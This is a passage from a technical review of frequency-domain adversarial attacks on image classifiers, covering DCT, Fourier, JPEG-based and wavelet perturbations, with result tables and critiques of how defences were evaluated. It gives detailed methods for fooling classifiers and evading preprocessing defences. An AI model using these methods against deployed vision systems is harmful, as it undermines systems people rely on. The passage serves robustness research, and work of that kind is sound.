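Awasthi, Yu and colleagues build the attack by placing two fixed layers in front of a ResNet-50. One layer computes the DCT of the image and the next computes the inverse, so without a perturbation the network gives its usual output. The attacker adds a perturbation z to the coefficients between the two layers and runs PGD on it:

$$z\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(z+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(T\,\nabla_xL(h(x+T^{\top}z;\theta),y)\big)\Big)$$

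When the search ends, the inverse transform produces the pixels, and the software clips them to their valid range.

Suppose a score depends only on the first of four pixels, so its gradient is 1, 0, 0, 0. The DCT of this gradient is 0.5, 0.65, 0.5, 0.27. All four values are positive, so the first step raises every coefficient by α. The pixels then change by 1.92α, −0.38α, 0.38α and 0.08α, and the score rises by 1.92α. An ordinary pixel step would raise it by only α.

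The same row of pixels shows how the allowed changes differ from those of a band-limited attack. The limit is 1 in every line of the table, which uses the slowest and fastest non-constant cosines.

| Attack | Largest change to the slow cosine | Largest change to the fast cosine | Largest change to one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel limit, all frequencies | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1 |
| Pixel limit, slow cosine only | 1.53 | 0 | 1 |
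| DCT limit, all frequencies | 1 | 1 | 1.92 |

Every perturbation that a band-limited attack can produce also falls within the ordinary pixel limit. A classifier that is robust to all perturbations within that limit is therefore robust to all band-limited attacks with the same limit, but it may still fail against an attack whose limit is set on the coefficients.

An attacker can also restrict a coefficient-bounded attack to a frequency band by setting the limit to zero for all other frequencies. In band-limited PGD, the sign step leaks energy into the excluded frequencies. Here it acts on the coefficients themselves, so only the final clipping can cause such leakage.

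### Training in one basis and testing in the other

In December 2020, Awasthi, Yu and colleagues published a cross-test of two ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10. One had adversarial training against pixel attacks and the other against DCT attacks, both with a limit on the largest change. For CIFAR-10 they set this limit to 0.06, or about 15/255, in both bases. PGD took 10 steps in training and 40 in testing. The results are in per cent:

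| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, pixel attack | Robust accuracy, DCT attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attacks | 80.2 | 44.0 | 27.3 |
| DCT attacks | 74.9 | 11.8 | 51.9 |

The DCT attack does more damage than the pixel attack to the pixel-trained classifier, but less to the DCT-trained one.

A limit of 0.06 on each pixel and the same limit on each DCT coefficient allow the same maximum Euclidean length, 0.06 × 55.4 or about 3.3 for a colour image, but the attacker can distribute that length differently. The DCT limit lets the 64 lowest-frequency coefficients of a colour channel change by a combined length of at most 0.48. Under the pixel limit, brightening every pixel by 0.06 changes each channel's constant coefficient alone by 1.92. The DCT-trained classifier was not trained on such large low-frequency changes, which may be why it does so badly against pixel attacks.

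Training against an attack also lowers the sum of absolute slopes that the attack exploits. This sum is taken over pixels for a pixel limit and over coefficients for a DCT limit. In the four-pixel example, it is 1 over pixels and 1.92 over coefficients, so the sum can be low in one basis and high in the other.

The size of each drop depends on the DCT and pixel limits chosen, so the larger drop in the second row does not show that DCT training generalises less well. A fair comparison would need accuracy curves over a range of limits. The test also has no ordinarily trained network as a baseline. Since PGD usually brings the accuracy of such networks close to zero on CIFAR-10, the figures of 27.3% and 11.8% probably reflect some protection carried over from the other basis.

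Awasthi, Yu and colleagues give a practical reason for attacking in several bases. Some defences try to detect pixel attacks by their traces in the DCT coefficients, and an attacker who controls those coefficients directly may be able to avoid leaving such traces.

### Limiting the largest Fourier coefficient

The attack of Faghri and colleagues sets one limit on the magnitude of every Fourier coefficient. It takes the DFT of the loss gradient, ĝ, and changes coefficient k by

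$$\hat\delta_k=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g_k}{|\hat g_k|}$$

The attack changes every coefficient by the full ε, with the phase that raises the loss fastest. Dividing each coefficient of the gradient by its magnitude keeps coefficients at opposite frequencies conjugate, so the perturbation is real-valued. For a linear classifier, one step gives the worst perturbation within the limit, but a deep network needs repeated steps. An attacker can also set a different limit for each frequency, for example to imitate blur.

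If the gradient is again 1, 0, 0, 0, its four Fourier coefficients are equal, and the attack changes the first pixel by 2ε and leaves the other three unchanged. In a photograph, a gradient concentrated around small features would also produce a concentrated perturbation. This fits the published pictures, in which Fourier perturbations cluster around subtle details of the object, while perturbations whose limit is set on the pixels look like random noise.

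Faghri and colleagues added the attack to AutoAttack and ran it on leading CIFAR-10 defences from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. For each classifier, they looked for the largest ε at which accuracy stayed within 1% of its clean value. By this measure, networks trained to withstand image corruptions but not adversarial attacks did about as well as adversarially trained networks. At ε = 20/255, all the classifiers had almost zero accuracy, although Faghri and colleagues describe the perturbations as perceptually small.

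The 1% criterion measures where damage begins. Two classifiers can lose their first 1% of accuracy at the same ε and have very different accuracies at a larger ε, so the two groups may not remain similar under larger perturbations. The collapse at 20/255 is also less surprising than it seems, because in orthonormal scaling this limit allows a change of length 4.3 for a colour image, compared with 1.7 for the usual pixel limit of 8/255.

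Restricting the attack to low frequencies made it much harder to fool an ordinary network. In the paper's example, the low-frequency attack needed an ε of 50/255, while the high-frequency and unrestricted attacks succeeded at 8/255. Faghri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that high-frequency attacks succeed more easily. But the low-frequency attack can change fewer coefficients, and a perturbation's greatest possible length is ε times the square root of the number it can change. On one channel, 26 coefficients with a limit of 50/255 allow about the same length as all 1,024 with a limit of 8/255. Some of the difference in ε could therefore come from the number of coefficients rather than from the network.

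### The JPEG attack

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) introduced a coefficient-bounded attack based on JPEG compression. It is one of eight core attacks in the paper's ImageNet benchmark, which tests classifiers on attacks they have not trained against. All eight use PGD to optimize variables that a fixed function turns into an image. In the JPEG attack, the variables are changes to the compressed coefficients, and the function is the JPEG decoder.

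The attacker applies JPEG's colour conversion and block DCT, then divides the coefficients by the quantization table and rounds them. The attacker then adds a number between −ε and ε to each quantized coefficient and reverses the steps to get back to pixels.

The limit applies after each coefficient is divided by its table entry, so a change of ε alters the original coefficient by ε times that entry. In the JPEG specification's example table for brightness, the entries range from 10 to 121 and are mostly larger at high frequencies. With that table, the attack could change some fine patterns about 12 times as much as the most tightly limited coarse one.

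To keep the rounding from masking the gradient, Kaufmann and colleagues use ideas from Shin and Song, who in 2017 replaced rounding with a smooth approximation. A standard one is

$$\operatorname{round}(c)+\big(c-\operatorname{round}(c)\big)^3$$

For c = 2.3, this gives 2.027, close to the rounded value of 2, but its slope is 0.27, so the search has a direction to follow.

The 2023 version of the paper reports each attack at three strengths. The table shows the results for the middle strength, in per cent. A study with human participants checked that attacks of this strength left the content of the pictures intact. The pixel attack is PGD with a limit of 4/255.

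| ImageNet classifier and training | Clean | Pixel attack | JPEG attack | Mean of the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, pixel limit 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, Euclidean limit 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, pixel limit 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 39.0 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base, pixel limit 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 52.6 | 25.8 |

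ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network. Another table in the paper gives its training limit as 8/255.

The two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks are within 5 points of each other under the pixel attack but 33 points apart under the JPEG attack. The different shapes of their training limits probably explain much of this. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so a pixel limit of 8/255 allows a perturbation of length 12 if every value changes, but only 0.03 if a single value does. The Euclidean limit allows a length of 5 in every direction, apart from clipping, so it includes many coefficient changes that the pixel limit excludes. Colour conversion and the JPEG table distort lengths, but evidently not enough to remove the protection gained by training with the Euclidean limit.

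However, the ViT, which was also trained with a pixel limit, kept over half its accuracy under the JPEG attack. It differs from the weak ResNet-50 in both architecture and training limit, so these results can't separate the effects of the two. DINOv2, which had no adversarial training, scored 14.3% against the JPEG attack, twice the score of the ResNet-50 trained on pixel attacks.

More recent figures in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) also show that Euclidean and JPEG robustness overlap. The paper trains classifiers against one attack each and then tests them on many. These are some of its results, in per cent:

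| Training attack | Clean | Euclidean attack | Pixel-limit attack | JPEG attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 91.1 | 70.0 | 29.4 | 64.2 |
| JPEG | 90.3 | 56.5 | 21.5 | 73.5 |
| Wood-grain overlay | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Against the JPEG attack, Euclidean training scores only 9 points below dedicated JPEG training. The last row, for training against an attack that draws concentric rings over the picture, shows that not every kind of adversarial training provides JPEG robustness.

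### Limits based on visibility

The JPEG attack gives coefficients unequal limits because it inherits a compression table. The visibility limits of Deng and Karam come instead from a model that Ahumada and Peterson developed in 1992 for choosing JPEG tables. For a wave of f cycles per degree, the smallest visible change in luminance is T, where

$$\log_{10}T=\log_{10}\frac{T_{\min}}{r+(1-r)\cos^2\theta}+K\,(\log_{10}f-\log_{10}f_{\min})^2$$

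The angle θ is 0 for horizontal and vertical waves and 90 degrees for fully diagonal ones. With r = 0.7, diagonal waves can be 1.4 times as strong as horizontal or vertical ones before people notice them. Deng and Karam assume a viewer 60 cm from a screen with 31.5 pixels per centimetre. At their brightness settings, people are most sensitive at about 5.4 cycles per degree. The threshold is 1.8 times as high at double that frequency and 11 times as high at four times that frequency.

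Deng and Karam convert these thresholds into DCT units and double them. On the 0–255 scale, the limits range from 6.3 for the most visible patterns in an 8 by 8 block to 68.8 for the finest diagonal pattern. The constant coefficient may change by up to 34.6, which brightens or darkens the whole block by up to 4.3.

They apply the limits to universal perturbations, computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested on 50,000 others. The starting point is the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with a pixel limit of 10. These are the fool ratios in per cent:

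| Network | Pixel limit | DCT limits, middle bands | DCT limits, middle and high bands | DCT limits, all bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 93.5 |
| VGG19 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 94.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 91.7 | 93.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.0 | 83.1 | 90.2 | 92.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.4 | 72.8 | 82.3 | 85.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 71.3 | 82.7 |

The perturbations also transferred to other networks better than pixel-limited ones. One computed on ResNet-152 in the middle and high bands changed an average of 75% of predictions across five networks, compared with 57% for the pixel-limited perturbation. On a VGG16 with a defence against universal attacks, the pixel-limited perturbation lowered accuracy from 66.3% to 62.5%, and the version with DCT limits on all bands lowered it to 51.1%.

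Part of the gain comes from allowing larger perturbations. If every coefficient reached its limit, the perturbation would have a Euclidean length of 188 per block, whereas a pixel limit of 10 allows at most 80. The middle bands alone allow 110, and the middle and high bands together allow 180. The comparison shows that longer perturbations can be hard to see if the extra energy goes to the right frequencies, but it doesn't show that DCT limits work better than pixel limits at equal length.

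On ResNet-50, perturbing the middle bands fooled the network far more often than perturbing the high bands, even though the high bands allow longer perturbations, up to 143 per block. The low bands allow only 54, which may explain their poor result. Histograms of the perturbation's coefficients support this explanation, because many low-frequency values sit exactly at their limits, while fewer high-frequency values do.

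Deng and Karam call the perturbation in the middle and high bands nearly imperceptible, based on example pictures. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, tested a similar idea with people. Their DCT thresholds also depend on the picture, since busy texture hides changes that would be obvious on a smooth wall. They computed the attacks on an Inception-v3 network and tested them on six other ImageNet networks, three ordinary and three adversarially trained.

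Ten volunteers compared each perturbed picture with the original for two seconds and scored its quality from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost no visible distortion). The table compares three existing attacks, at a pixel limit of 14 on the 0–255 scale, with versions that use the DCT thresholds. FGSM takes one gradient step, MIM takes several with momentum, and DIM also transforms the input at random between steps. Success rates are percentages averaged over the three networks in each group.

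| Attack | Success, ordinary networks | Success, adversarially trained networks | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.5 | 22.0 | 1.79 |
| FGSM with DCT thresholds | 28.4 | 31.2 | 3.79 |
| MIM | 49.2 | 28.0 | 2.12 |
| MIM with DCT thresholds | 42.3 | 36.7 | 3.80 |
| DIM | 66.9 | 32.1 | 2.15 |
| DIM with DCT thresholds | 55.2 | 45.8 | 3.58 |

Wang, Feng and colleagues chose the strength of the DCT versions so that their success rates over all six networks would roughly match those of the pixel attacks. The DCT versions then produced much better-looking pictures. When the researchers instead weakened the pixel attacks until an automatic measure rated both sets of pictures about equally good, the DCT versions succeeded 10 to 13 percentage points more often.

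The DCT versions do worse against the ordinary networks but better against the adversarially trained ones, a difference the averages don't show. This is what one would expect if adversarial training had protected mainly against the kind of perturbations a pixel limit allows.

These attacks have no strict coefficient budget. The paper states the thresholds as limits, but its algorithm uses them as weights. Each step multiplies the gradient by the threshold and a constant, and no later step brings the coefficients back within the limit. The amount of change therefore depends on the size of the gradient as well as on what people can see.

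### Changing amplitude and phase

An attacker can also change the amplitudes of the Fourier coefficients and leave their phases alone, or the reverse. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, did this to compare vision transformers with convolutional networks. Starting from an image with amplitudes M and phases φ, they produce

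$$x'=\mathcal F^{-1}\big\{M\,m\,e^{i(\varphi+p)}\big\}+d$$

and clip the result to the valid pixel range. The amplitude attack adjusts the factors m, the phase attack adjusts the shifts p, and the pixel attack adjusts d. Each attack minimises λ times the Euclidean difference from the original image, minus the classifier's loss. The weight λ controls the strength, so this is a penalty and not a fixed budget.

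A phase shift of p moves a coefficient of amplitude a by a distance of 2a sin(p/2), or about ap for small p. Equal phase shifts therefore move large coefficients further than small ones, and in photographs the large coefficients are at low frequencies. The amplitude attack also tends to move large coefficients further, because it multiplies M. This choice of variables biases the search towards low frequencies, though the classifier's sensitivities can offset that bias.

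Kim and colleagues compare different kinds of attack by plotting their success against the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of image quality in decibels. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, PSNR is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared change. The typical change to a pixel is 0.03 at 30 decibels, 0.01 at 40 and 0.003 at 50. They tested the attacks on pre-trained ImageNet classifiers, using images from a 2017 attack competition.

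ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 were most vulnerable to the pixel attack, while two sizes of ViT and Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, were most vulnerable to the phase attack. DeiT-S, another transformer, behaved more like a ResNet. It was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, and a version without this training was most vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other transformers.

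When the attacks were strong enough to fool the networks often, the transformers withstood the pixel attack at least as well as the ResNets but were more vulnerable to the phase and amplitude attacks. When the perturbations were very small, above about 45 to 50 decibels, ViT and DeiT-S were about as robust to the phase and amplitude attacks as the ResNets. Larger transformers and ResNets were more robust to all three attacks than smaller versions.

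The phase attack mainly distorted high frequencies on ResNet-50 and low frequencies on the other networks. When Kim and colleagues allowed phase changes only in the highest band, the attack became more effective against ResNet-50 but much less effective against ViT-B.

The ResNet-50 result means that the unrestricted search was imperfect, as with the low-frequency attacks of Sharma and colleagues. The same reasoning applies to the comparison between phase and pixel attacks. For images of one size, perturbations with equal PSNR have equal Euclidean length, and the pixel attack can produce any image that the phase attack can. Where the phase attack does better, the pixel search has therefore missed perturbations it could have found. The results are good evidence that testing with pixel attacks alone can overstate a transformer's robustness, but not that transformers have a weakness outside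 the Euclidean pixel budget.

Kim and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this reading. They moved in a straight line from each clean image to its attacked version and tracked the internal features of ViT-B and Swin-B. The features changed direction sharply at some points on the way to the pixel-attacked image, but moved nearly straight on the way to the phase-attacked one. A gradient search makes steadier progress when the features move in a straight line.

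They also tried to show that phase matters more than amplitude by shrinking each towards zero. ViT-B still classified 85.6% of the images correctly after every amplitude was cut by 90%. But the Fourier transform is linear, so this cut multiplies every pixel by 0.1, and the result shows that ViT-B can classify very dark images. Shrinking the phases, by contrast, moves the waves relative to one another and destroys the edges.

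Combining the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of another is a better test. ViT-B gave 33.9% of these hybrids the label of the phase picture and 0.3% the label of the amplitude picture. ResNet-50 did so for 2.0% and 0.1%, and nearly all its other answers matched neither picture.

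## Perturbing wavelet coefficients

Each wavelet coefficient has a location, a scale and an orientation, so an attacker can change, for example, the fine vertical detail at the rim of a wheel without altering the rest of the image. Such attacks work well against undefended classifiers. It is less clear whether they expose weaknesses that pixel attacks do not, because the main studies did not strictly limit changes to the wavelet coefficients.

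### From one coefficient back to the pixels

In a 32 by 32 channel, adding 0.2 to a single coefficient in the finest HL subband, which holds left-right differences, changes only one block of 2 by 2 pixels. The coefficient's pattern has entries of ½ and −½, so the block's left pixels become 0.1 brighter and its right pixels 0.1 darker.

An HL coefficient at level 3 passes through the inverse transform three times. Raising it by 0.2 changes four approximation coefficients at level 2, the left two by 0.1 and the right two by −0.1. The second pass spreads each of these changes over four approximation coefficients at level 1, giving 16 changes of ±0.05. The third pass changes 64 pixels by ±0.025. These pixels form an 8 by 8 block whose left half is slightly brighter and right half slightly darker than before.

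In general, changing a level-k coefficient by a alters each pixel in a 2ᵏ by 2ᵏ block by a/2ᵏ. The three changes in this table all have a Euclidean length of 0.2.

| What changes | Pixels altered | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| One Haar detail at level 1 | 4 | 0.1 |
| One Haar detail at level 3 | 64 | 0.025 |
| One Fourier wave | nearly all 1,024 | 0.009 |

It takes many Fourier waves to produce the same local changes. The level-1 change alters 961 of the channel's 1,024 Fourier coefficients, and the level-3 change alters 700.

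Other wavelets are less compact than Haar. The Daubechies wavelet db2 has filters of four values, so a level-1 coefficient covers 4 by 4 pixels, a level-3 coefficient covers 22 by 22, and neighbouring patterns overlap.

Defenders can use this localisation too. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* describes a filter for adversarial patches, strong patterns confined to part of a picture. The filter computes a Haar decomposition of the greyscale image at several levels, flags where the smoothed detail exceeds a threshold, merges the flags from all levels and blurs the flagged regions.

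### Attacking chosen subbands

Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *WaveTransform*, run PGD on one or more subbands. The attack starts from the image plus random noise of up to 8/255 per pixel and decomposes it into LL, LH, HL and HH. It then moves the chosen subbands θ along the sign of the loss gradient:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\gamma\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_\theta L\big(h(\mathrm{DWT}^{-1}(\theta,\theta_{\text{rest}})),y\big),\qquad\gamma=0.05$$

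The inverse transform turns the subbands back into an image. The attack then clips every pixel to its valid range and to within 8/255 of the original, and repeats the cycle up to 20 times. If the classifier still predicts the correct label, the attack starts again from new noise, up to 20 times in all. The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent.

| Subbands attacked | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | Multi-PIE faces, ResNet-50 | TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 |
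|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.38 | 87.88 | 99.41 | 75.29 |
| LL | 3.11 | 59.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| LH | 7.10 | 78.51 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| HL | 6.56 | 72.73 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| HH | 13.77 | 80.56 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| LH, HL and HH | 1.03 | 70.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All four | 0.16 | 58.36 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, perturbing the low-frequency LL subband reduced accuracy more than perturbing any other single subband, and perturbing the diagonal detail subband, HH, reduced it least. This comparison is fair for the Haar wavelet because each subband has the same number of coefficients and the same maximum perturbation length under the pixel limit. Perturbing the three detail subbands together reduced accuracy more than perturbing LL on CIFAR-10, but less on Fashion-MNIST. On the other two datasets, nearly every attack brought accuracy close to zero, so ranking the subbands would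 require a smaller pixel limit.

Clipping may explain part of LL's lead on Fashion-MNIST, whose images have black backgrounds. Changing a detail coefficient brightens some pixels and darkens others, but black pixels cannot get darker, so clipping removes part of the change. Changing an LL coefficient can brighten every pixel in its block, which avoids this loss on a black background.

The random start also makes it harder to separate the effects of the subbands, since it adds noise to all four. This noise rarely fools a CIFAR-10 network by itself, but it is more likely to do so at least once in 20 fresh starts.

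The pixel limit makes this a pixel-bounded attack restricted to certain subbands, so ordinary PGD can reach every image that the wavelet attack can. PGD did slightly better, leaving 0.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.01% on ImageNet, compared with 0.16% and 0.05% for the wavelet attack on all subbands. The step size may explain the difference. When the attack uses all four Haar subbands, each step changes either one pixel in a block by 0.1 or all four by 0.05, and both changes exceed the limit of 0.031.

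Adversarially trained networks held up much better than undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of one ResNet-50 fell from 87.0% to 60.8%, and that of a Wide ResNet fell from 84.9% to 62.7%. An undefended ResNet-50 kept only 0.16%. Training against pixel attacks evidently gave a great deal of protection, as one would expect when the pixel limit still applies. Anshumaan and colleagues instead present the drops in the trained networks as evidence of the attack's strength.

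The perturbations also transferred between networks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 each classified about 94% to 95% of clean images correctly, and images perturbed to fool either network roughly halved the other's accuracy. Changes to low frequencies transferred better than changes to high ones. These figures may understate how well the perturbations can transfer, because the search stops as soon as the network it is run on makes a mistake.

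### Changing only the details

In *Adversarial Attacks with Time-Scale Representations*, Santamaria-Pang, Qiu and colleagues (2021) kept the approximation coefficients and replaced the detail coefficients. They wanted an attack that needs no access to the target model and takes a single pass per image.

A generator network makes the changes. It receives the three detail subbands of each colour channel at one level of a db2 transform and returns new ones. The inverse transform then rebuilds the image from these and the original approximation subband. The generator is trained to make a surrogate classifier, Inception-v3, predict the class to which it gave the lowest probability for the clean image. A perturbation can exceed the budget, but the loss then adds a penalty for visible differences in structure.

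The table gives fool ratios, in per cent, on 1,000 ImageNet images with the smallest budget, 0.05. The "pixel generator" has the same training goal but works on pixels. The last row is a pixel attack that sends the target hundreds or thousands of queries to estimate its gradient. The three right-hand columns are for defended classifiers: one behind JPEG compression, one that alters its input at random, and one behind a learned denoiser.

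| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | JPEG | Randomisation | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel generator | 84.4 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 10.7 | 12.3 | 13.4 |
| Details at level 1 | 91.1 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 57.8 |
| Details at level 2 | 81.1 | 96.5 | 97.3 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 33.9 |
| Details at level 3 | 34.2 | 84.4 | 88.7 | 30.7 | 30.3 | 13.6 |
| Pixel attack with queries | 91.1 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 89.5 |

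The attack transferred very well to ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which were not used to train the generator. Perturbing the finest details (level 1) was most effective, but level 3 has only a sixteenth as many coefficients, so the ranking may not reflect how sensitive the networks are to each level.

The largest gap between the two generators is on the defended classifiers. Part of this gap may come from the size of the perturbations. In a separate test, the wavelet perturbations had relative Euclidean lengths of 4.2% to 5.4%, compared with 3.3% for a pixel generator and 1.4% for the query attack. But size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because when Santamaria-Pang and colleagues raised the pixel generator's budget fivefold, its fool ratio behind JPEG rose only to 23.3%. The location of the perturbations may also matter. In their pictures, the wavelet perturbations are concentrated at edges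 and in textured areas, where JPEG keeps more of the detail, and are faint in flat backgrounds.

The wavelet generator succeeded without being adapted to the defences. This is strong evidence that the defences are weak, but little evidence that they are especially vulnerable to wavelet perturbations, because the query attack changed only pixels and fooled all three defended classifiers more often.

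### The same limit at different levels

Neither attack sets a fixed limit on each coefficient, and any such limit would have to allow for scale. *T-MLA* (Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues, 2025) gives the ranges for pixels between 0 and 1. At level k, Haar approximation coefficients lie between 0 and 2ᵏ, and detail coefficients lie between −2ᵏ⁻¹ and 2ᵏ⁻¹. A uniform grey of 0.5 therefore has approximation coefficients of 1 at level 1, 4 at level 3 and 16 at level 5.

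This table shows what a limit of 0.06 on every coefficient allows in a 32 by 32 channel.

| Level | Range of approximation | Pixel change from one coefficient | Greatest length of one subband's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0 to 8 | 0.0075 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0 to 32 | 0.0019 | 0.06 |

An attack with this uniform limit can change the image far more at the finest level than at the coarsest. If the attack succeeds mostly by changing fine detail, the reason may be the limit rather than the classifier's sensitivity to fine detail.

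Dividing each coefficient by 2ᵏ before applying the limit corrects this. The rule is equivalent to

$$|\Delta c_k|\le2^k\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.03, the limits at levels 1, 3 and 5 are 0.06, 0.24 and 0.96. Under these limits, a change to a single subband alters each pixel by at most 0.03 and has a Euclidean length of at most 0.96, whatever the level. The rescaled approximation coefficients are block averages and range from 0 to 1.

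The factor of two also fits how the typical size of coefficients grows from level to level in photographs. Under the 1/f² law, every octave has the same energy, and each level has a quarter as many coefficients as the one before, so their root-mean-square size doubles. Kalmykov and colleagues measured the largest coefficient in each subband on two sets of photographs and found that it grew by a factor of about 1.9 per level.

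Changes in several subbands can still add up. A three-level transform has nine detail subbands and one approximation subband, so a single pixel can change by 10ε unless the attack has a separate pixel limit. The rescaling is only for limits on the largest change. A Euclidean limit should use the original orthonormal coefficients, because rescaling them would break Parseval's identity.

With the published settings, the limits in *T-MLA* instead decrease as the levels get coarser, from 0.097 at level 1 to 0.054 at level 2 and 0.03 at level 3. In pixel terms, this favours the finest level over level 3 by a factor of 13. The size of each change also depends on the size of the coefficient, because the attack replaces a coefficient w by sign(w) log(e^|w| + n). A value of n = 0.1 moves a coefficient of 0.1 by 0.087 but a coefficient of 2 by only 0.013, so strong edges stay nearly intact. This may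 help to hide the perturbation, but it doesn't give the levels equal budgets.

### Networks that discard detail

If fine detail carries much of the perturbation, a network might become more robust by discarding it. *WaveCNet* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) does this inside the network instead of filtering the image. Wherever a convolutional network downsamples its feature maps, *WaveCNet* applies a wavelet transform and keeps only the LL subband.

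The change addresses the way strides merge different frequencies. A plain stride of 2 gives the same output for the rows 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, −1, 1, −1, but the Haar low-pass filter turns the first into 1.41, 1.41 and the second into 0, 0. In two dimensions, keeping only the Haar LL subband is the same as average pooling multiplied by two.

This works for ordinary noise. With the symmetric wavelet Cohen (2,2), a ResNet-101's accuracy on clean ImageNet images rose from 77.4% to 78.3%. Its error on noisy images fell from 75.3 to 65.1, on a scale where the older network AlexNet scores 100. VGG-16 gained accuracy on clean images but did no better on noisy ones.

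The adversarial results are much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues made all their adversarial images on an Inception-v3 network and then tested the other networks on them. On the PGD images, the ordinary ResNet-101 scored 53.9% and the wavelet version 58.3%, but the attack was not adapted to either ResNet. When Anshumaan and colleagues ran PGD directly on an ordinary ResNet-50, it kept 0.01% of its accuracy on ImageNet. The gain of four points therefore shows that perturbations from Inception-v3 transfer a little less well to the wavelet network, and about one of those points matches its better accuracy on clean images. It is almost no evidence of robustness to an attacker who computes gradients through the wavelet layers, which are linear and do not block gradients.

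*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) includes a more demanding test of a wavelet pooling layer. It trains each network adversarially with one-step attacks at 8/255, then tests it with AutoAttack at the same limit. The paper's own method uses a Fourier transform to remove high frequencies exactly. Robust accuracy is in per cent.

| Down-sampling | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
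|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.09 | 11.13 |
| Wavelet pooling | 5.92 | 0.00 | 13.76 |
| Fourier cut | 36.69 | 38.37 | 15.40 |

The Wide ResNet with wavelet pooling scored 90.9% against the one-step attack used in training and 0.00% against AutoAttack, so it had not learned to resist stronger attacks. The Fourier cut prevented this failure, but it is not a defence by itself. Without adversarial training, it raised accuracy under PGD at 1/255 only from 7.2% to 10.0%.

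A wavelet layer may work better if it keeps some of the high-frequency detail. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) compares keeping only the low frequencies with a pooling layer that also uses the high ones, and its tests include adaptive attacks. On CIFAR-100, the layer that used both was more robust to every attack but less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, each layer was more robust than the other to some attacks.

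### Denoisers that use subbands

A denoiser tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. The simplest wavelet version shrinks every detail coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. Li and colleagues tried this with a threshold of 0.1, and it lowered a ResNet-50's relative error on noisy images from 81.3 to 79.5. They did not test it against attacks. Coefficients below the threshold have no gradient, so such a test would have to account for gradient masking, as with JPEG.

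In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to denoise images. At each of three scales, the network extracts one set of features from the image and another from the sum of the image's three detail subbands. It combines the two sets by attention and reconstructs a clean image. They then freeze the denoiser and retrain the classifier on attacked images that have been denoised.

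They chose this design after finding that attacks corrupt the detail subbands most. Random pixel noise would produce a similar pattern, because three of the four subbands at level 1 hold detail and would receive three quarters of the noise's energy.

These results are percentages for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with a pixel limit of 0.05 (about 13/255). The classifier's clean accuracy before the defence was 92.1%.

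| Defence | One-step attack | PGD | PGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser only | 71.7 | 74.8 | 68.8 |
| Denoiser and retrained classifier | 84.1 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| Adversarial training | 61.7 | 64.8 | 58.8 |

Pramanick and colleagues describe no attack that takes gradients through the denoiser, and their results suggest that they did not adapt the attacks to it. An attack that follows the defended system's own gradient should do clearly more damage with many steps than with one, but PGD is barely stronger than the one-step attack in the second row and weaker in the other two.

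Such results are some evidence of robustness against an attacker who does not know about the denoiser, but they cannot support the claim that the system is more robust than an adversarially trained one. An attack adapted to the denoiser would be easy to run, because the wavelet transform, the denoiser and the classifier are all differentiable.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

There is much less evidence on wavelet perturbations than on Fourier and cosine ones, for which researchers have mapped sensitivity one frequency at a time, cross-tested training in two bases and compared transformers with convolutional networks. The wavelet evidence comes mainly from *WaveTransform* and the time-scale attack, and both were tested on convolutional designs that are now about ten years old.

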